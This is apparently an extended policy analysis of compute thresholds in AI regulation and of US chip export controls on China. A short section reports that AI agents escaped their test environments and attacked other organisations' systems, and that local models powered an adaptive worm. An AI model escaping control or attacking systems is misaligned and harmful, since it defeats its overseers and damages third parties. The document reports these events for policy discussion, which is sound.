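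In the same month as the executive order, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggested a third option, an initial threshold set at the compute used to train models like GPT-4 or Claude 2. If the estimates for those models are right, the threshold would have been between 4 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^25 operations.

Cost may also have been a factor. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark assumed a price of $2 per hour for each chip and added 50% for bugs and failed runs. He estimated that 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million and 10^26 about $104 million. He thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many companies, including European ones, had spent $10 million. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating more companies than it had expected.

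Later proposals also differ on what level is dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. The four that give numbers would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Some of this thousandfold difference reflects different attitudes to caution, but the range would probably be smaller if anyone had measured where the danger starts.

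### Four links from compute to danger

The case for using compute as a sign of danger depends on four claims:

1. More training compute leads to lower prediction error.
2. Models with lower error are more capable.
3. More capable models are more dangerous.
4. Developers can work out a model's training compute before they release it, and others can check the figure.

The link between compute and error has the best evidence, since scaling laws describe it directly and Hoffmann's group used theirs to predict that Chinchilla would beat Gopher. The main objection is that compute is only one input. Chinchilla and Gopher used the same amount but differed clearly in ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also cites research which found that improvements in algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with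 10^26 operations three years later using a sixteenth of the compute, which is below the EU's threshold.

Lower error usually goes with more capability. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in the exam-style test and on 58 of 62 tasks in another collection. But particular skills are much harder to predict than average performance. Models in the GPT-3 series could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance rose sharply. Some researchers argue that such jumps are an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. A finer measure may not help much with safety, because an attack on a computer system either works or doesn't. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, though further scaling reversed the trend on several of them. A regulator who knows a model's training compute can therefore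 make a fair guess at its general capability, but not at whether it has a specific dangerous skill.

When officials adopted the thresholds, the claim that more capable models are more dangerous was the step in the argument with the least direct evidence. The case for it is that many skills can be used for both good and bad purposes, and that people rely more heavily on capable models, so failures do more damage. But more capable models may also make fewer mistakes, and Heim and Koessler thought nobody had the data to say which effect was larger. They also pointed out that risk depends on who wants to misuse a model, how well society can defend itself, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Hoffmann and colleagues tested one kind of harm directly, generating 25,000 samples from Chinchilla, and found almost the same average toxicity score as for the less capable Gopher (0.087 against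 0.081). Toxic text is a very different harm from biological weapons, but the result shows that harm need not rise with capability.

Small models can also be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues mention a narrow drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it for the most toxic molecules it could find. Anderljung and colleagues wanted more targeted rules for such systems, which no threshold for general-purpose models would cover.

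Compute is easier to measure than any of the alternatives. Developers plan large training runs carefully because the runs are expensive, and cloud companies know how many hours of chip time they have billed. But there is no agreed standard for what to include, so two developers could count the same work differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also found that regulators had no independent technical means of verifying the compute that companies report, or of knowing whether those companies had disclosed every relevant run. A developer might also train a model to just below the limit and release it for others to train further.

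Even if each step from compute to danger holds as a tendency, the overall relationship is weaker than any single step. Suppose the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and danger were each 0.8 (an invented figure), and compute affected danger in no other way. The correlation between compute and danger would then be only about 0.5.

### The case for a first filter

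Defenders of thresholds accept most of these objections. Heim and Koessler propose first using a compute threshold to separate the few models that might be dangerous from the many that almost certainly are not. Developers and regulators then test those few, and the results determine which safety measures are necessary. Because compute is a cruder measure than testing, duties based on it alone should be lighter. If the tests show that a model is harmless, its developer should be able to drop any precautions taken in the meantime.

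Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to assess. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment of a contaminant only if its concentration exceeds a set level. The EU requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users, without claiming that reaching that number makes a platform harmful.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add practical reasons for focusing on compute. Large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, people can count operations, and a few companies make the most important equipment. These reasons explain why compute is easy to govern, but they don't show that it is a good measure of danger. They write that "compute alone does not determine AI capabilities", and recommend exempting small-scale computing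 from controls and reviewing those controls periodically. Six of the paper's 19 authors had also signed the 2023 proposal, so the two papers are not fully independent support for the idea.

Hooker objected in 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using training compute thresholds as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler think this criticism overlooks the purpose of a filter. A filter can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as wrongly including a model imposes little burden and there is another way to catch the dangerous models it misses. Whether a law meets these two conditions depends on its details.

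The executive order largely met the first. It required companies to report their plans, their security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but it did not require them to change the model. The order had no separate way to cover dangerous models below the compute threshold, apart from the Secretary's power to change the threshold.

The EU's Act lets the Commission designate models below the compute threshold, and it lets developers contest their classification. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Heim and Koessler judged that the Act mostly fits their scheme, as long as the detailed codes of practice tie the required safety measures to test results.

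SB 53 keeps less of the two-stage idea, because its definition of a frontier model does not add a capability test to the compute threshold. But the law relies mainly on transparency, so wrongly including a harmless model does relatively little damage. SB 1047 would have required safety testing at the same compute threshold, and a crude measure is harder to defend for that purpose.

A compute threshold used as a filter must also remain selective. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and two exceeded the American threshold of 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above the EU threshold and 81 above the American one. The European Commission can raise its threshold or add others. In April 2026, however, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated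 regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update.

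## How the compute threshold came back into dispute

A background assumption comes back into dispute when someone has a reason to question it and other people have to answer. Researchers gave reasons to question training compute thresholds in 2024, but legislators kept using the same numbers. The dispute widened only in autumn 2026. By then, AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other companies' computers, and politicians had to choose a number again for a draft federal bill. In December, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less compute than California's threshold.

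### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold would probably fail to reduce risk. In one of her examples, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters released a year earlier, in 2023. The smaller model had trained on more data (about 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion) but used about a fifth of the compute, estimated at six operations per parameter per token.

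Hooker still wanted regulators to consider compute. She suggested a threshold that moves with the field, such as one covering the top few percent of each year's models, alongside other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler defended compute as a first filter but accepted that thresholds need updating. That left a fairly narrow disagreement about whether governments would follow the filter with better tests and keep the threshold up to date. A drawback of Hooker's moving threshold is that a developer can't know before training whether its model will be among the year's largest, whereas it can know in advance whether the model will exceed a fixed threshold.

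Hooker had co-authored the 2023 proposal, so it was hard to dismiss her as an opponent of regulation, but her objection did not change the European or American threshold.

### Why California kept 10^26 after the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, less than three months after Hooker's paper appeared. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that he objected mainly because the bill covered all large models regardless of risk, instead of risky models of every size. His veto message warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. This is close to Hooker's argument, but the similarity doesn't show that he took it from her.

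*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) mentions other complaints about the bill, concerning new legal liability, compulsory shutdown capabilities and identity checks on cloud customers. Several of the largest AI developers also fiercely opposed it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Any of these complaints, or the developers' opposition, may have influenced Newsom more than doubts about the compute threshold.

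Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, agreed with him that regulators should look at more than size. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the researchers wanted to combine several factors, including a model's benchmark results and its number of commercial users, and to let the thresholds change with the technology.

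SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, nevertheless defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations as the bill he had vetoed. Legislators changed the obligations of companies above that threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, an Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million a year in July 2025 to avoid overburdening start-ups. By September the figure was $500 million. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents. Developers that also exceed the revenue threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, according to the National Law Review, send the state risk assessments, normally every three months.

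This arrangement probably explains why SB 53 kept the old threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler had argued that duties based on compute alone should be light, and in SB 53 they are. A company could also check in advance whether it exceeded the threshold, which it could not do with a test of downstream harm. The legislators put off addressing Newsom's point about small models. Their finding about the future risks of such models ends, in AGORA's copy of the statute, with the words "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

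SB 53 made the compute threshold harder to change in one respect. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency replace the threshold by regulation from 2027, but under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, which takes effect only if legislators pass it.

### What 10^26 operations buys three years later

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute developers need to reach a given level of capability. If it improves by a factor g each year, the compute that a given capability requires after t years is:

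C(t) = C₀ / g^t

C₀ is the compute a capability required at the start, and g is the factor by which that requirement falls each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that g is about 6. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, the month of President Biden's executive order, would take 10^26 / 6^3, or about 5 × 10^23, in October 2026. That is slightly less than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. The older estimate, that the required compute halves every nine months, gives a much slower decline.

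| Date | Operations needed if efficiency doubles every nine months | Operations needed if efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| October 2024 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| October 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 13, but both put the requirement below the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the sixfold rate, it falls below the threshold in early 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

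The calculation has several weaknesses. Ho and colleagues combined models' results on many benchmarks into a single capability scale, then compared capability with training compute. For many models, the compute figures are outsiders' estimates. The sixfold gain is an average, so it may not hold for a specific dangerous skill or for very small models. The last row of the table assumes that the trend continued after the paper appeared. The starting point is hypothetical, because GPT-4, the leading model in October 2023, had probably used only about a fifth of 10^26 operations. The table is therefore better evidence that a fixed threshold lets more capable models through each year than it is for any particular number.

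Distillation further weakens a fixed compute threshold. A provision on distilled models, like the one in New York's RAISE Act, may be hard to enforce because a regulator would have to know that distillation had taken place, and a developer may have trained its model on the outputs of a rival's model.

Training compute does not include the compute used when people run a model. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the successful ones. Such a model can do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer. California's definition includes compute for reinforcement learning but not the compute a model uses to answer questions.

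Figures that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published on 4 December 2026 show how much these later stages can add. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same prediction error (0.904) after pretraining, the initial training on text, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on a scale that Anthropic uses to compare general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower error, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. Prediction error was therefore a poor guide to capability among these models. The 2020 paper on scaling laws, on which Kaplan was first author, had left open whether lower error would translate into better performance on useful tasks.

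### Too high and too low at once

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold, but growth in computing budgets is a reason to raise it if it is to stay selective. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with wide 90% ranges of 103 to 306 and 45 to 148. The paper also considers a relative threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecasts that it would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

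Whether a compute threshold is too high or too low depends on its purpose. It has to fall as efficiency improves if legislators want to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, but rise with the leading companies' budgets if they want to catch only those companies' models. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities compares models with the most advanced ones, which fits a rising threshold. Newsom objected to SB 1047 because smaller models can be dangerous too, and a higher threshold makes that problem worse by exempting more of them.

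### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems. The obvious gap in California's law was its definition of an incident, not its compute threshold, since neither company is small. According to CalMatters, companies have to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which the law sets at 50 or more deaths or $1 billion of damage. People who wanted stricter rules asked for a definition that would cover the hackings.

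In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including some ideas from the bill he had vetoed. They published their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the agencies recommend that companies report any loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone is hurt, and that the deadline for most reports fall from 15 days to two. Legislators have not yet acted on these recommendations.

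The recommendations also use compute for a new purpose. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much they give to AI systems that do AI research, and the state could cap that share. Such a rule depends on a claim about what happens when AI speeds up its own development, not on the belief that a larger training run produces a more dangerous model.

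Which companies the new standards would cover is less clear. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", while Wiblin understands them to apply to every large frontier company. The difference would matter a great deal to a small developer and bears on whether the state has accepted Newsom's original point about small models.

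In June, University of Toronto researchers provided some evidence for that point by showing that publicly available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading computer worm that adapts its strategy as it moves between devices. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes this as even more concerning than the escape of OpenAI's agents. Models that people run locally usually fall far below the legal thresholds. For example, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eightieth of California's threshold. But lowering the threshold far enough to include such models would also cover a very large number of harmless ones.

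### Anthropic's 10^25 and Sacks's 10^27

The argument over the number itself moved to Washington in October 2026. On 17 October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, complained on X about an Anthropic-written bill circulating in Congress. The draft classified models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the draft would also have overridden a good deal of state law, possibly including California's threshold.

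Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his main argument that the bill would cover developers of systems much less capable than the leading models, which use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and the rules might protect them from competition.

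Sacks had a point about cost, since by Clark's earlier estimate a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, which many companies can afford. But a model trained with 10^25 operations isn't necessarily harmless just because others use a hundred times more. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year, a model trained at that scale in October 2026 is about as capable as one that would have taken 2 × 10^27 operations three years earlier, well above every threshold then under discussion. Sacks compared small developers with today's leaders, but a legislator worried about biological attacks would want to compare small developers' models with the level of ability that makes an attack feasible, which neither 10^25 nor 10^27 measures.

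Kaplan's post of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, undermined the idea that a typical frontier model takes 10^27 operations to train. He was answering a proposal from OpenAI, but his figures also bear on Sacks's. IT之家 reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of them had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high, and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capability.

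If Anthropic counts operations the way California does, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under California law. The company would still have duties as a developer if even one of its models exceeded 10^26 operations, but it would not have to publish the transparency report the law requires for the others. In 2023 the usual worry about the threshold was that no existing model reached it, but by 2026 a company could be among the leaders with most of its models below it.

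The disclosure also suggests a possible motive for proposing 10^25, since a higher threshold would miss much of what Anthropic itself sells. But the number is also consistent with a less flattering motive, which is that a lower threshold would burden Anthropic's smaller rivals.

### Figures that only developers can check

Sacks's 10^27 and Kaplan's "most under 10^26" are both hard for outsiders to verify. Outsiders can estimate training compute from a model's size or a company's chip supply, but the leading companies rarely publish the details needed for an accurate estimate. If Kaplan is right that estimates of Claude's compute were too high, the people who made them could not have known until he said so. They can't check his statement either, because he gave an upper limit for most of the models and did not publish a figure for each one.

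Investors had the same trouble in November with a chart attributed to Anthropic's presentation for its stock market listing. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) reports that the chart showed how far the company had cut the compute needed for pretraining. The line rose steeply from July 2024 to October 2026, but the vertical axis had no numbers, and a footnote described the points as approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT said the footnote left the chart without content. A former Anthropic employee replied that the footnote was routine legal wording and that people should take the chart seriously.

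Another document for the listing stated that "compute efficiency" had risen more than fourfold between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. That figure measures revenue per unit of compute, so a policy paper that cited it as a measure of better algorithms would misrepresent it.

Giving outside evaluators access to a company's internal data helps only in part. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 11 weeks of such access. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper with Kaplan, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder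 to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

McCandlish's concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but it creates a problem for any rule based on compute. The better a company becomes at training capable models with little compute, the more it has to lose by explaining how, and the less outsiders know about whether the threshold still works. California's November recommendations would let licensed evaluators see the relevant information and pass their findings to the state unredacted. That could settle the question for regulators, but researchers and legislators elsewhere would still have to take the regulators' word for it.

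### Lower the number, add other tests or drop compute

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 is the simplest change, but its effect wouldn't last. A tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about two and a half years at the older, slower rate. It would also roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, if the median forecasts are right. A lower threshold therefore makes most sense if the duties it triggers are light, which would also answer part of Sacks's objection.

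Adding a revenue test, as SB 53 does, spares small companies the cost of compliance. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, goes further and reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and spending on AI, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. But revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply, not how dangerous its models are, and a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it has sold anything. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, tries to close this gap by also listing funds raised, research spending and number of employees, together with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a separate capability requirement.

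Capability tests could follow a compute filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed, or replace it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different replacement in the proposal Kaplan was answering. He wanted companies to compare models, and agree on shared safety limits, by their prediction error after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quoted a METR researcher who thought this much better than compute alone because it would reflect efficiency gains. Kaplan objected that companies could game it, and that a limit on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning. Such a limit would also have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. A limit on pretraining compute alone would have similar problems.

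The relative threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, would stay selective without constant amendment. But regulators would need to know the size of that run, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that they could not learn it from public estimates. California's Department of Technology must face some of these choices soon, because its first recommendations on the definition of a frontier model are due by 1 January 2027.

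## Chip export controls and the claim that compute limits a rival

Export controls are rules about which goods, software and knowledge companies may send abroad. Since October 2022 the US government has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips from China. The policy depends on the claim that advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a few countries control the supply, so a rival without the chips will fall behind. This claim is related to the one behind compute thresholds. One of the officials who designed the controls has since acknowledged that he couldn't prove the part about compute at the time.

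### From think-tank papers to the White House

That official is Ben Buchanan, who in 2020 wrote *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He explained to policymakers that machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data", and called these three ingredients the AI triad. In a *Foreign Affairs* article that summer, he singled out computing power and argued that the US should stop concentrating on data.

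His CSET colleague Saif Khan had already looked at where governments could restrict the supply. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as a key constraint on Chinese chipmakers. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones. Khan thought coordinated controls on these machines could preserve the American and allied advantage. The summary on CSET's website adds that the controls could keep China dependent on imported chips for high-end AI, so his plan assumed that China would go on buying them.

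Abdelhady (2020) reports in *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware* that the commission, which advised Congress and the president, also recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. Abdelhady quotes the commissioners as writing that countries with better access to high-end chips will "generally" have an inherent advantage in deploying AI.

Buchanan and Khan both joined the Biden White House in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan describes a small group there who shared a conviction about compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 and the 2020 paper on scaling laws had persuaded them, but he says the idea "wasn't proven in any meaningful way back then". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire, another member of the group, likewise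 says "we had a theory" that the scaling laws would hold.

This is better evidence of influence than a citation, because the same people did the research and worked on the policy. But both men were speaking in hindsight about a policy they are proud of, and they may give their early theory too much credit.

### Sullivan's speech and the 2022 controls

Until 2022, the US tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that for foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Elsewhere in the speech, he described AI as a source of scientific discovery, growth and military modernisation, but never as a danger in itself.

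Later accounts replaced chips with AI in Sullivan's statement about the lead he wanted. *Where the Chips Fall*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes him as wanting a lead in "force multiplier technologies like AI". He did call computing technologies, including AI, force multipliers, but in a different part of the speech. The paraphrase is a fair guess at what he had in mind, though he did not make that claim about AI himself.

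The controls of 7 October 2022 restricted sales to China of advanced chips, chip design software and chipmaking equipment, including foreign products made with American technology. Officials justified the controls by pointing to how China might use the chips. Buchanan recalls that they talked about nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and a law journal article, *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, quotes their concern about surveillance of citizens. Alan Estevez, who ran the controls, told The Wire China that AI would drive future military operations.

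Buchanan considers the public reasons completely true and thinks the policy would have been sound even if AI had never become very powerful, but this is only partly convincing. Concern about nuclear modelling supports some limit on chips for supercomputers, but the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the ban covered every buyer in China, even for harmless commercial uses. A ban that broad makes more sense if compute determines a whole country's progress in AI. The group held that theory, but officials mostly left it out of the justification.

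### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers. It also restricted exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of some advanced closed models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Kharon, a research company, one of the administration's reasons was that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Officials did not say they doubted that compute mattered, and they issued new guidance aimed more narrowly at China. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the administration had only issued a press release saying it planned to rescind the rule. Most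 of the rule remained in the regulations until November 2026.

### The rules on chip sales in 2026

The US loosened its controls at the start of 2026 and tightened them at the end of the year. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps a product's shipments to China at half its shipments to American customers. The stated reasons are US technological superiority and leadership in AI, the same kind of reason Sullivan gave for tightening controls. But one stated purpose of the conditions is to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States, a much weaker goal than keeping the largest possible lead.

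In November, BIS issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An A100, for example, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and scores about 5,000, so the limit equals roughly 2,400 such chips. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

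BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that those rules never expressly mentioned rentals.

Congress may go further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. One would let Congress block chip sales as it can arms sales, another would require location tracking for advanced chips, and the third would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking tools. Nvidia says it has stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

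Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, trace the push to a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. New research on compute was not the immediate cause.

### Is compute decisive?

The case for chip controls has four premises: compute largely determines who leads in AI, a few countries can control the supply of chips, China cannot find substitutes or manage with less compute, and the resulting delay is worth the drawbacks.

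Some advocates now treat the importance of compute as settled. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who argues for stronger controls, writes, "The conclusion is simple: Compute is the lifeblood of the AI economy." The scaling laws and the record of large models since 2020 give him good reason to think compute is important. But Anthropic has disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models took, which suggests that better algorithms can make up for having much less of it.

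Supporters of the controls have also widened the claim, which in 2022 was mainly about training. ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview with Lennart Heim, covers models that reason before they answer. If a model takes ten seconds to respond instead of one, it occupies the chips ten times as long, so a country short of chips can serve fewer users. CNAS (2025) adds that researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Both points are plausible, but they make the claim harder to test, because a Chinese model that matched the American ones would refute only the part about training.

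### Can governments control the supply?

American companies' chips made up 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. A few companies also make most of the chipmaking equipment. That gives Washington a strong position, but the 96% counts chips by supplier, so a smuggled Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre would presumably count as American.

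Chinese companies have found several ways around the controls. After October 2022, Nvidia sold them slightly slower chips with what BIS called "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. BIS restricted those chips a year later. Companies then rented chips in Southeast Asia or got them through smugglers. Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

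The number of restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China is uncertain. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that they draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total. That would be around a million H100-class chips if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking.

Buchanan acknowledges that BIS is chronically underfunded but thinks the government could enforce the controls if it tried. The record so far supports the point about underfunding better than the point about enforcement.

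### Can China substitute or economise?

McGuire and Huang disagree about whether China can make its own substitutes for restricted chips. McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia, while Huang has called China "nanoseconds behind". Neither is neutral, because Huang's company sells chips and McGuire helped design the controls. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* supports McGuire's view, finding that equipment restrictions have significantly set back Chinese chipmaking.

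Critics reply that the controls push China to develop its own technology. Phenomenal World (2025) judged them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* points out that China's plan to replace American chips is older than the controls. So not all of China's progress since 2022 is a reaction to them.

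The best-known evidence on economising on compute comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released V3, which performed close to the leading American models, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. According to the V3 technical report, training took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

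The $5.6 million that many people repeated as the cost of building DeepSeek's model excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek had stated. It also excluded the price of buying the chips.

Critics of the controls took DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as proof that China could do without the best American hardware. Defenders answered that the H800 chips DeepSeek used were also American, slightly slower models that Nvidia sold legally until October 2023. TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025) makes this point. In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the low cost was roughly in line with the normal trend in efficiency and argued that controls mattered more than ever. DeepSeek's founder had told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

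V3 could not settle the argument, because DeepSeek trained it on chips bought before the stricter rules applied. It does show that about 3 × 10^24 operations were enough to train a strong model in 2024. A data centre at the limit in the November 2026 rule could perform that many in about 51 days at full theoretical speed, or about four months at 40% of that speed. If developers can still use compute as efficiently as DeepSeek did, Chinese companies could train capable models on rented chips under the rule without a licence.

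To tell the readings apart, outsiders would need to know how much compute Chinese developers used for later models and where it came from.

| How Chinese models keep up | What this counts against |
|---|---|
| With far less compute than American models | The claim that compute is decisive |
| With many smuggled or rented American chips | The claim that governments can control supply |
| With large numbers of Chinese chips | The claim that China cannot substitute |
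| By training on American models' outputs | The claim that controlling chips is enough |

### How far behind are Chinese models?

CNAS predicted in July 2025 that the capability gap between the two countries "should widen" if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. The available estimates don't show the gap widening. Amodei had put V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that models with downloadable weights were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

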